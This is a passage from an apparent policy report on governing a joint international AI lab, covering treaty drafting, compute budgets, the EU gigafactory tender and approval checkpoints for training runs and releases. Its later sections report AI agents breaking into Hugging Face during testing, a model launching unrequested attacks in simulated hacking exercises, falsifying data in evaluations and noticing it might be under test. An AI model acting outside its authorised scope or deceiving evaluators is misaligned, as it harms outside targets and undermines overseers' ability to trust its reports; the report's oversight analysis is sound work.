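The founders also postponed the hardest questions. The partners accepted American dominance because the agreement promised a renegotiation, which was meant to bring definitive terms into force by 1 January 1970. As the United States had expected, the new terms were less favorable to it. COMSAT lost the management, and the American share of the votes, originally about 60%, was capped at 40%. But the new terms came into force three years late. The interim agreement had no end date, so the old terms applied until the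 members had agreed on new ones.

Governments might find it harder to agree on a joint AI lab than they did on satellites. According to Forethought, the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, and governments have been less involved in developing AI. Allies that make essential chip-making equipment can hold out for better terms, which gives them more influence but probably lengthens the talks. The leading AI companies would also have to accept the arrangement, whereas the American government created the satellite company COMSAT for the purpose.

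### Shortening the process, and what it costs

A small founding group has fewer positions to reconcile, although ITER's six members still needed 18 months to choose a site. It also disadvantages the countries left out. In 2025, a European Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo, for its article *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, that the EU normally aimed the initiative at its own members. That could exclude Switzerland, which hosts CERN. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations argued in the same article that a bigger group would be more successful. If the founders require unanimity for admission, as CERN and ITER do, any one of them can keep a latecomer out permanently. Writing the entry conditions into the treaty would reduce that risk.

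An interim charter saves time by putting off disagreements, and Forethought's draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members would make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee that rules on whether AGI has arrived, who would call the conference, or whether the interim rules would lapse or continue if members missed the deadline. It is also unclear whether the American 52% or the organisation's ownership of the models would survive the renegotiation.

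The five-year deadline is also tight. Intelsat's members took four years from their first conference to bring a definitive agreement into force, so talks that took as long would have to start within a year of AGI. Until they finished, the organisation would run on its interim rules, possibly through the most important period of its existence. The United States gave up some control of a satellite network, but a country with a majority of the votes over AGI might be much less willing to compromise.

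An earlier deadline would help, as would a default that the dominant member dislikes, such as equal votes if the talks fail. But a country that foresees this default may refuse to sign. ITER's treaty lasts 35 years and requires the council to decide on any extension at least six years before the treaty expires. A joint lab could set a similar deadline with a shorter interval.

Provisional application lets work start between signature and ratification. ITER's members signed a separate arrangement for provisional application on the same day as the treaty, and it took effect at once. The interim council met straight after the ceremony, according to *Nations Sign Nuclear Fusion Reactor Pact* (2006). Within the EU, *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) allowed the provisional organisation to hire staff, sign contracts, hold property and obtain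 licences. The permanent body would take over these obligations. ITER could therefore work during the 11 months that ratification took.

In return, the members accepted weaker commitments. They promised to follow the treaty only as far as their domestic laws allowed, and any of them could leave the arrangement on 120 days' notice (text in Lexaris 2006). Parliaments also had to judge a project that was already spending money. For a joint lab, the sensible limit would be to buy land and recruit staff provisionally but withhold weights and sensitive research from any member that had not ratified.

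Keeping technical rules separate from the treaty makes them faster to change after the founding. CERN's council recommended amendments to the convention in December 1967, but every member had to accept them in writing, and they came into force 37 months later, in January 1971. The council can amend the Financial Protocol, which governs budgets and accounts, by a two-thirds vote. An amendment adopted on 22 December 1970 took effect in 26 days, and one in October 1954 took effect by the end of the two-day session that adopted it. In exchange for this speed, governments accept that a majority can change rules that bind them, so CERN's members added the condition that no change to the protocol may conflict with the convention.

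An annex can be as slow to change as the treaty it belongs to. ITER's annexes on intellectual property and site support are an integral part of its treaty, so changing them takes a unanimous council and ratification by all seven members. But the reactor's design is in an engineering report that the treaty refers to, and the council can adopt supplements to that report without unanimity.

### Technical rules in the wrong document

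The easiest way to misclassify a decision is to write its answer into the treaty. The compute limit on members' own models is the clearest example. If a 2023 treaty had contained MAGIC's limit, which was a thousandth of the one Forethought proposed in 2026, and amending it took as long as at CERN, members who recommended a change in January 2024 would have waited until February 2027. Until then, they would have had to obey an obsolete limit or ignore it, and ignoring it would have made other clauses easier to ignore.

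Forethought avoids this by letting the organisation vary the limit. But its draft treaty fixes a definition of AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A five-year countdown to renegotiation begins when a system meets that definition. If a system took over most AI research but remained too expensive for many other jobs, the countdown would not start. To renegotiate, the members would have to amend the treaty or wait until 2045.

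CERN's convention requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available, which suits particle physics. If the founders of a joint AI lab copied that requirement, they might commit the lab to publishing the weights of every model, and removing the obligation by treaty amendment could take years.

Drafters can also make the opposite mistake of putting too little in the treaty. If a simple majority could change voting shares or the ownership of the models through an annex, the larger contributors could take away what the smaller ones had joined to get. A clause belongs in the treaty if a government would have refused to join had the clause been different. A clause that is likely to be wrong within three years, about the time an amendment takes, belongs in a document that the council or the technical board can change.

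The compute limit determines what members give up, and the number soon goes out of date. The treaty could require members to respect a limit but let the technical board change it by up to a factor of ten each year, while the council decides on larger changes. Three tenfold changes, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, would have covered the thousandfold difference between the two proposals without a treaty amendment.

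## Budgets and compute purchases, decided yearly or over months

The treaty may settle how members share the lab's costs, but the money comes from budgets that most governments vote on once a year. The lab then spends much of it on compute, and a supplier's offer may stay open for only weeks or months. The list therefore has separate entries for the annual budget (decision 11) and the next generation of chips (decision 2).

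National budget calendars determine how long a budget decision takes. If the members fix their spending plans at the end of September for the year that begins in January, a lab that asks for more money on 1 June can have it in seven months, but one that asks on 1 October has to wait fifteen. For compute purchases, sellers set the deadline. A chip maker with other customers will not hold a delivery slot for long, and a grid operator may promise the same power to somebody else. A lab that does not commit within a few months pays more, waits longer or starts again with another site.

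### The EU's gigafactory tender

In 2025 and 2026, the EU tried to buy computing time on a very large scale, but the purchase had to wait for the budgets. The European Commission announced its "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models, in February 2025, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The buyers are the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that provides supercomputers, and 18 member states. Groups of companies would build and run up to seven gigafactories, and the buyers would pay for a guaranteed share of the computing time over five years without owning the facilities.

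| Step | What it involves | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The Commission announces the plan and asks who is interested | February 2025, then an informal call the same year |
| Specification | The EU widens EuroHPC JU's legal mission, and EuroHPC JU publishes the tender | January to July 2026 |
| Tender | Companies form consortia and prepare bids | 30 July to 30 December 2026 for large sites, to 4 February 2027 for medium ones |
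| Approval | Experts score the bids and the governing board chooses | Planned for early 2027 |
| Contract | The board approves the contracts and the parties sign | Planned for 2027 |
| Delivery and installation | The consortia build the sites and install the first chips | Up to 18 months after signature |
| Expansion | The consortia add the remaining chips | Up to 12 months after new EU money arrives |

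If the parties sign at the end of June 2027 and the builders use all 18 months, the first gigafactories will open at the end of 2028, about 46 months after the announcement. Defining the purchase, arranging the money and choosing the sellers would account for 28 of those months, and building and installing for only 18.

The Commission had expected to make its selection by the end of 2025. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said it had expected four or five participants and received 77 proposals for 60 locations. The tender opened more than half a year late, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. EuroHPC JU then extended the original deadline of 12 November 2026 three times. With three weeks left and no offers, it moved the deadline to 3 December, as Economía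 Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. On 5 November it gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February, and on 25 November it gave bidders for large sites until 30 December. The extensions lengthened the tender from 15 weeks to 22 for large sites and 27 for medium ones.

At the start of December 2026, both parts of the tender were still open and EuroHPC JU had awarded nothing. The Commission still planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* gave the first half of 2027.

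National budgets caused at least part of the delay. EuroHPC JU will not select a bid unless the host country has firm money for the first phase. In its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU said the February deadline was meant to give member states time "to complete their national budgetary procedures". Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable and said that the states had asked for it. To allow for slow budgets, EuroHPC JU had told applicants that a state that had not yet adopted its 2026 budget could make a provisional commitment and replace it with a firm one six weeks before tenders closed, which was 1 October under the original deadline.

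The delay also made extra work for bidders who were ready on time. When EuroHPC JU changed the dates in November, it cancelled every draft and bid already in its system for technical reasons and asked the consortia to resubmit them.

### The same purchase by a private company

A private developer also has to define what it needs, choose a supplier, sign a contract and install the equipment. But it can do so without publishing a specification or asking a parliament for money, and it can negotiate with one supplier while it prepares the site. A company that had begun an 18-month build on the day of the Commission's announcement would have finished in August 2026, within weeks of the tender's opening. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company bidding in the tender, is already building its data centre near Prague and will run it whether or not it wins, according to e15.

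The difference in scale was already large before the gigafactory plan. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC JU's eight supercomputers, most of them from an older generation, and cited a report that Microsoft was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. Private money can be uncertain too. Petropoulos and colleagues pointed out that the American Stargate project announced $100 billion for data centres in January 2025 without having secured all the funding.

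A public tender takes longer than a private deal, but it lets the lab compare bids. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), five to seven independent technical experts and three to six financial experts assess the bids. Half of the final score depends on technical and financial quality and expected impact, a quarter on scale and service, and a quarter on price for a given performance. If a director-general signed with one chip maker without comparing bids, members whose companies lost the business would want to know why.

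A slow procedure can also expose a weak plan before anyone spends billions on it. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews in which unnamed industry experts doubted that many European companies would rent computing power to train their own models. The account is second-hand and the interviewees may be bargaining for better terms, but low demand would justify hesitating. A joint lab would face less risk of low demand because it would use the compute itself.

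A joint lab could buy time in someone else's data centre instead of building its own, and would then wait only for the contract and the chips. But the gigafactory terms require operators to provide a single, undivided block of chips for a large training run only "on a best-efforts basis". A lab that needs 40,000 chips at once for three months could not rely on that, so it would have to negotiate a guarantee or own the cluster.

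### What a budget fixed a year ahead misses

Juijn and colleagues asked for €30–35 billion over three years, or roughly €10–12 billion a year. The whole gigafactory programme is meant to raise a little over €30 billion for seven projects, about two-thirds of it from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at only around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match.

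Large American companies spend far more and change their plans faster. In mid-2026, Amazon raised its investment plan for the year to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its own to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026). Amazon's figure is about six times the three-year request for a European lab, although it also covers spending outside AI. If a joint lab had decided in December 2025 to spend a tenth as much as Alphabet planned to spend in 2026, it would have fallen below a tenth by the end of July, and under a yearly budget it could not have caught up before January 2027.

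A budget fixed a year ahead can also commit the lab to outdated chips. EuroHPC JU measures the size of a gigafactory in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. In its scoring table, which relies on manufacturers' specifications, one Nvidia B200 counts as 3.2 H100s and one Nvidia Rubin as 7.27. If a budget line specified 10,000 B200s and the Rubin went on sale before the lab placed the order, each chip it bought would have less than half the computing power of a Rubin. The members should approve a sum and a purpose, and leave the choice of chip to whoever signs the order.

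Even a target set in computing power becomes outdated during a long purchase. A large gigafactory must eventually have the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, and xAI's cluster had 100,000 chips in 2024. The gigafactories will probably not reach that size before 2029, because the money for expansion depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028. Bidders can propose more, and they earn extra points for sizes up to 200,000, but the minimum will be about five years behind xAI's cluster. Models will also advance during such a purchase, and how far depends on how short AI timelines are.

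### Multi-year commitments and options

Governments can avoid waiting for each year's budget by committing money for several years at once. In July 2026, Portugal authorised up to €200 million between 2027 and 2033 to buy computing time from an EU-backed facility on its territory, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). Such a commitment lets the seller borrow against seven years of expected income.

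The EU could not promise as much, because its long-term budget ends in 2027. It offers €1 billion for the first phase of the seven gigafactories and up to €4 billion more for the second, but the €4 billion depends on the next budget, which governments have not agreed. Even so, bidders must submit a binding plan for the second phase. A joint lab would face the same problem if its most expensive purchase fell just after a budget period ended, so its members should consider the lab's hardware plans when they set budget periods.

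A purchase option lets the buyer settle the terms first and decide on the quantity later. EuroHPC JU will sign a framework contract with each winner, containing the general terms, and then place orders through separate "specific contracts". When it orders more computing time for the second phase, it will update the price with a formula and will not have to hold another tender:

new price = 0.8 × old price × change in inflation index × change in compute price index + 0.2 × old price

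Suppose the old price is €2.50 per chip-hour, the inflation index rises by 5% and market prices for computing fall by 40%. The new price is 0.8 × 2.50 × 1.05 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.50, or €1.76. A new customer might pay €1.50, so the public buyers would pay 17% more to avoid a new tender. That is probably worthwhile if it saves a year, but not if the market is full of idle chips.

EuroHPC JU also keeps a reserve list. Bids that pass the quality threshold but are not funded stay on it for 12 months, and the governing board can extend the list by up to 12 more for bidders who agree. If more EU money arrives, the next bidder in the ranking can get a contract without a new competition. But a good bidder may have sold its site or power to another customer by then, particularly if the list is open for two years.

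Options on electricity matter as much as options on chips. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reported that on 26 November 2026 the Portuguese government guaranteed its candidate site for an AI gigafactory a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, enough for roughly 260 megawatts. The guarantee applies if Portugal wins, so the government settled one of the slowest parts of the project before the award. But the power is being held for a bid that could fail, and someone else may need it in the meantime.

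### Spending thresholds and reserve funds

The most common way to speed up purchases is to let the executive sign contracts below a set value without asking the members. At CERN, management awards smaller contracts under the organisation's procurement rules, while larger ones need approval from the Finance Committee, where every member state has a seat. This keeps ordinary contracts away from the full council but still lets governments examine the expensive ones.

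EuroHPC JU delegates less in the gigafactory tender. Its executive director proposes the ranking, but the governing board must approve both the choice of consortia and the contracts before anyone signs. Two board approvals are reasonable for contracts worth hundreds of millions of euros, but a joint lab's board that handled every chip order this way would have to approve each purchase twice.

Thresholds give executives a reason to split contracts. Under a limit of €100 million, an executive could order €400 million of chips in five lots of €80 million without consulting the members. To prevent this, the charter could count related orders together and cap the executive's total commitments each year. Thresholds also go out of date. If each generation of chips costs the lab three times as much as the last, an order that cost €90 million in one generation would cost €270 million in the next,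 and every important purchase would go back to the members. A limit set as a share of the annual budget would last longer than one in euros.

A reserve fund is useful for unplanned costs. ITER needed one because a design change could make one national agency's parts more expensive, and work could wait while the members argued about who should pay. In 2015, its council approved an action plan from a new director-general, Bernard Bigot. The plan created a reserve fund for such changes and an executive board on which he sat with the heads of the national agencies. The director-general could then settle a technical question and pay for the consequences without first negotiating a new division of costs.

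A joint lab would have similar disputes if members contributed chips or data centres instead of money. A reserve for unplanned purchases can also run out. A reserve of €1 billion would cover two purchases of €400 million between council sessions, and a third would have to wait for the next session. Finance ministries also dislike leaving money idle and may subtract an unspent reserve from the next year's contribution, which gives the executive a reason to spend it before the end of the year on something the lab does not need. Letting the reserve carry over from year to year, up to a fixed ceiling, removes most of that incentive.

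### One purchase, with and without standing authority

Suppose the council meets in mid-June and mid-December, and on 20 July a supplier offers the lab €400 million of chips. The offer lasts 60 days. Delivery takes six months after the order, and installation takes two more. If the executive has standing authority, meaning advance permission to sign contracts of this size, it can check the offer in three weeks and sign. Otherwise the decision waits for the council's meeting on 15 December. By then the offer has lapsed and the next delivery slot is nine months away.

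| Stage | Standing authority | Half-yearly session |
|---|---|---|
| Offer arrives | 20 July | 20 July |
| Lab signs | 10 August | 15 December |
| Chips arrive | 10 February | 15 September |
| Cluster starts work | 10 April | 15 November |

The cluster starts 219 days later if the council decides. Of those days, 127 come from waiting for the session and 92 from losing the delivery slot. An extra council meeting in September would have prevented most of the delay, if ministers could have met before the offer lapsed.

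The earlier comparison of speed and error applies here too. Suppose the executive chooses badly 10% of the time and the council 4%, and that a bad choice wastes 30% of the price, or €120 million. The council's better judgement is worth 6% of €120 million, which is €7.2 million, or about €33,000 for each of the 219 days of delay. The lab should wait for the council only if a day's delay costs less than that. A lab that spent €30 billion over three years would spend about €27 million a day, so a delay that wasted 1% of its daily spending would cost far more than the council's judgement saved.

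The result depends on how much harm a delay does. A European lab competing with American companies would lose ground for seven months, but under MAGIC's monopoly a late cluster might do little harm or even give safety researchers more time. Members who worry that more compute means more dangerous models could reasonably prefer the slower route, although the approval of each training run gives them more direct control.

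Whatever the error rates, the executive's standing authority should cover only purchases that the approved budget can pay for in full. Contracts that commit later budgets should go to the council. An electricity contract, for example, might bind the lab for ten years, and if the executive could sign it alone, the executive would in effect be setting future contributions.

The council could make most of its judgements before an offer arrives. At the June session, members could approve a maximum price for a given amount of computing power, a list of acceptable suppliers and a latest delivery date, and let the executive accept any offer that met those conditions before December. Accepting the July offer would then take three weeks. If its price were 10% above the maximum, the executive could take it to a small finance committee that met by video within two weeks, which would still leave more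 than three weeks before the offer lapsed.

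## Approving training runs and model releases within weeks or days

A joint lab has to decide what to train on its chips and who may use the resulting models. Most of these decisions must be made within a few weeks, and some within days. A missed deadline rarely causes harm, because nothing starts without approval. But these approvals are needed much more often than budget approvals, and a cluster of expensive chips may sit idle while the technical board reviews a request.

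### Four checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that her board of technical experts vote at four checkpoints: before pre-training, after pre-training, before the lab's own staff use the model, and before each extension of the model's access to systems, data or computing power. In pre-training, the first phase, a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. The board would receive the safety case and a separate team's estimate of how likely each serious harm would be if the lab went ahead.

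The safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. If the board could refuse only models shown to be dangerous, a lab that ran few tests would get approval easily. Hastings-Woodhouse cites American nuclear regulation, under which a reactor's designers must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The board she proposes would set similar limits for AI. A joint lab should limit its total risk for the year, because sixteen checkpoints in a year at a risk of 1 in 10,000 each would add up to about 1 in 625.

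Requiring a supermajority can make a board much less likely to approve an unsafe model. Suppose a board has nine members who judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of voting for an unsafe model and an 80% chance of voting for a safe one. If approval takes five votes, the board approves an unsafe model 9.9% of the time. Requiring six votes lowers that to 2.5%, but raises the chance of rejecting a safe model from 2% to 8.6%. The stricter rule is worthwhile when a team can return with better evidence in a few weeks. Since real members' errors are correlated, the actual gain would be smaller.

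The table gives rough estimates for a cluster of 100,000 chips. At an assumed €2.50 per chip-hour, leaving the cluster idle costs €6 million a day.

| Checkpoint | What the board needs to see | Time to produce the evidence | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Size, data and aim of the run; tests of the previous model; security of the data centre | 2–4 weeks | Nothing if the team applies early, otherwise up to €6 million a day |
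| After pre-training | First tests of the new model for dangerous abilities | About a week | Up to €6 million a day |
| Before internal deployment | Tests of whether the model keeps to its instructions; monitoring; an emergency plan | 2–4 weeks | Few idle chips, but staff work with an older model |
| Before more permissions | The access requested, the model's instructions, who will watch it | 1–3 days | Almost nothing |

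Before pre-training there is no model to test, so the board has to judge a forecast. The team can write most of the safety case while the previous run is still going. If the team waits until the chips are free, a four-week review wastes €168 million of computing time, or perhaps half that if smaller experiments fill the gap. Some of the evidence also requires engineering work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company then stopped part of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

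After pre-training, the tests themselves can be quick. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts had Astra, its new flagship model, attack a browser without their help. Astra developed a working attack on a version that lacked some protections in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. But Astra was already a capable agent, whereas a freshly pre-trained model does not follow instructions reliably. Testers would first have to train it a little more to find out what it can do, so a week is a reasonable allowance. Idle chips are harder to avoid at this stage because post-training cannot start without this particular model. Leaving them idle for a week would cost up to €42 million.

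Before internal deployment, the board can approve some uses and refuse others. For example, it might let the model write safety tests but deny it access to the lab's monitoring software. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the safety case to include an emergency plan, as American regulators require before licensing a nuclear power plant. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced a similar check before internal deployment for Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it acts as its makers intend, before any internal use. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

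Requests for more permissions would be frequent and small, but a single sentence in a permission file can make a large difference, at least in a simulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access happened to be switched on. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A joint lab might get several requests a week, too many for members to study each one carefully and decide it by supermajority. The board could approve standard packages of access in advance and vote separately only on access that could have lasting effects, such as an open internet connection.

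### How often approvals fall due

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the board at regular intervals (perhaps quarterly), whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list, and whenever effective compute grows by a set amount. Effective compute treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more chips. According to her 2025 survey, OpenAI had the strictest rule, testing its models at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic tested at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind at every sixfold rise. Companies revise these rules, so a lab that wants to copy a threshold would need to check the current documents. For example, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026.

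The time between reviews follows from the growth rate:

days between reviews = 365 × ln(size of the step) ÷ ln(growth in a year)

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Juijn and colleagues reported a ten-billionfold rise between 2010 and 2023, which is nearly sixfold a year. Better algorithms may contribute another factor of three, which would bring the total to fifteenfold a year. Both estimates are uncertain, so the table shows a range.

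| Yearly growth of effective compute | Days per doubling | Days per fourfold rise | Days per sixfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 157 | 314 | 406 |
| 10 times | 110 | 220 | 284 |
| 15 times | 93 | 187 | 241 |
| 30 times | 74 | 149 | 192 |

If the board took four weeks at each of the first three checkpoints, a model would spend 84 days waiting for approval. With 15-fold annual growth, the board would finish with one model nine days before the next was due if it reviewed at every doubling, and more than three months before if it reviewed at every fourfold rise. A joint lab could ask for a written report at every doubling and a vote at every fourfold rise.

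A single lab's compute won't grow this smoothly. A new cluster may quadruple it in a week, so that two doublings happen at once. But the lab knows the installation date months ahead, and the board can schedule its review to match. Algorithmic improvements are harder to plan for, because the lab's own researchers estimate how much each one is worth, and a team that wants to avoid a review could give a low estimate. Quarterly reports partly address this problem.

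Hastings-Woodhouse also wants teams to report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop. If the reporting level were one doubling below the stopping level, the board would have about three months' warning. This estimate assumes that abilities grow in step with compute, and she warns that they may jump instead.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. A model at this level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

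| Date in 2026 | Days since the warning | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0 | OpenAI warns about Astra and pauses internal work with it that falls short of new security rules |
| 28 August | 21 | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions |
| 1 September | 25 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | 27 | OpenAI opens Astra to a limited set of organisations |
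| 28 September | 52 | AISI publishes its findings on simulated attacks |

In those 27 days OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws, because it suspected that Astra had already been exposed to the flaws in one public benchmark. It also added monitors that can interrupt a task. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI was approving its own release. A joint lab's board would have to read the evidence and question the people who produced it, which might add a week.

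OpenAI next decided to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, despite strong commercial reasons to release it. The company had planned the release for October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on 29 September, less than four weeks after the first customers received the earlier Astra model, that internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment and task authorisation. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay, so the decision may not be final.

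The GPT-6.1 case also shows that reviews triggered only by compute can miss problems. OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its authorised scope, yet some of the reported problems with its successor concerned scope too. A minor update may use less than twice the effective compute of the previous model, and would then trigger no review. The board should therefore not carry a model's approval over to its update, and should require at least the behavioural tests to be repeated.

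### How long outside testers get

Outside testers usually have much less time than the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer windows take more of the developer's staff time and can delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the testers examine a different version from the one customers get.

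Only 19 working days passed between OpenAI's warning and the eve of Astra's release, so even a tester who received the model on the day of the warning would have fallen short of the European figure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. OpenAI reports that in one of Apollo's tests Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. At Astra's rate, a tester needs about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Apollo ran far more than that in its three days, so the obstacle was interpreting the result rather than machine time. In 41% or 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this and the short window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

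AISI also ran short of time and did not finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra through long tasks. Its simulated hacking exercises were still valuable, because OpenAI's own test, which tempted Astra to break into a decoy system, had found no attempts. OpenAI included AISI's findings in its system card on 3 September, so it knew about them when it released Astra. It relied on its safeguards, which AISI's exercises did not test.

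AISI published its own results on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in those results, Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the release date, AISI was still studying whether Astra attacked only when it believed the targets were simulated. A board voting that day would have had the alarming figures without knowing how far to trust them.

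Testers may not have time to check late changes to a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI had been unable to verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that relying on a company's word for this is no longer acceptable. A joint lab could freeze the version the board will vote on and reserve a few days at the end for testers to check any repairs.

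A joint lab could also use the weeks available for testing better than companies do. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window, since testers who see the probabilities a model assigns to its answers need fewer samples. Companies worry that outsiders with such access will leak their secrets. A joint lab could instead have testers who work on site and prepare their tests while the model is still in training. These testers might come to identify with the lab, so member governments could second them from their own institutes and have them report to the technical board instead of the director-general.

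### Limited release, general release and published weights

A lab can widen access in steps, and only publishing the weights is impossible to undo. The steps therefore belong in different response classes.

A joint lab could approve a release to a few known users within days, because it can monitor each of them and cut off their access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of trusted testers. A few days of limited use produce little evidence about what a larger public will do with a model, so a joint lab might set a minimum of two weeks before the general release.

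General release needs weeks of evidence because many more people will try to misuse the model, and withdrawing it would hurt customers who depend on it. Safeguards also get in the way of honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned its monitors might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A limited release would show how often that happens.

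Deciding whether to publish a model's weights should take months. When OpenAI released Astra, its confidence rested largely on safeguards that run on its own machines, such as account monitoring and systems that interrupt suspicious tasks. Those safeguards don't protect a downloaded copy, and the model's own training to refuse failed on 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test, even before anyone had altered the model. Before a vote on publication, testers should try to remove the model's safeguards and measure what the altered model can do. A copy given to a member government is almost as hard to recall as published weights, because nobody can verify that the government has deleted every version.

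Before publishing the model, the lab could offer it online for six months and watch how people use it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that the tests missed, and that six months of use would reveal it four times out of five. Waiting would remove a 4% chance of irreversible harm but delay publication by 182 days. This is worthwhile if publishing a dangerous model would do more damage than about twelve years of delay (182 ÷ 0.04 = 4,550 days). The delay does relatively little harm because most users can reach the model online in the meantime.

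Some people would lose more than others from a delay in publishing a model's weights. Outside researchers need the weights to study the model's internal workings, and a small country may want to run the model on its own machines. The delay also protects less if other developers have already published the weights of similarly capable models, so the board should compare the model with what anyone can already download. Members may want to keep the final vote on publication for themselves.

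### Slow approval as a fault and as a safeguard

If the effective compute of the largest runs grows 15-fold a year, it almost doubles in the 84 days that three four-week reviews take, so a lab with competitors could fall well behind. Slow approval also keeps useful models from people who need them. OpenAI argues that models with strong cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do, but defenders can't use a model that the lab keeps to itself. The reviews may also tempt staff to evade them by keeping a run just under the threshold or calling a new model an update.

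Events in 2026 provide evidence for the other side. AISI's fuller findings appeared 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI reason to hold that model back. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at GPT-6 Astra's launch that the company must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it lacks confidence in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Companies find it hard to do this on their own. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks competition is likely to weaken their safety thresholds and that a single government project could more easily keep to its own. A joint lab would have that advantage only if it had no close rivals, which is part of MAGIC's plan but not the European one.

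Much of the disagreement depends on what happens during the delay. A 45-day approval in which testers work for ten days and the file waits in a queue for the rest is no safer than a ten-day approval, and it delays the lab by five weeks. The charter could set a minimum time for testing and a maximum time for deliberation. Testers might get 20 working days and the board another five to vote, with refusal as the default if it does not. For releases, much of the testing could overlap with the last weeks of post-training, and the team would know in advance the latest date for an answer. If the testers found something alarming on their last day, the board could extend the period once, for a fixed number of days and with written reasons.

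## Halting a run, withdrawing a model and answering an incident within hours

Approvals can take weeks, but the lab usually has only hours, and sometimes minutes, to stop something that has gone wrong. Decisions of this kind on the list include suspending an employee's access (5), abandoning a run (8), withdrawing a model (21) and cutting off a model that acts outside its instructions (22). Blocking a method of bypassing safeguards (19) and warning governments of a break-in (16) are just as urgent. AI companies and governments made several such decisions in 2026 and have published enough dates to show how they spent the time.

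### The halt ladder

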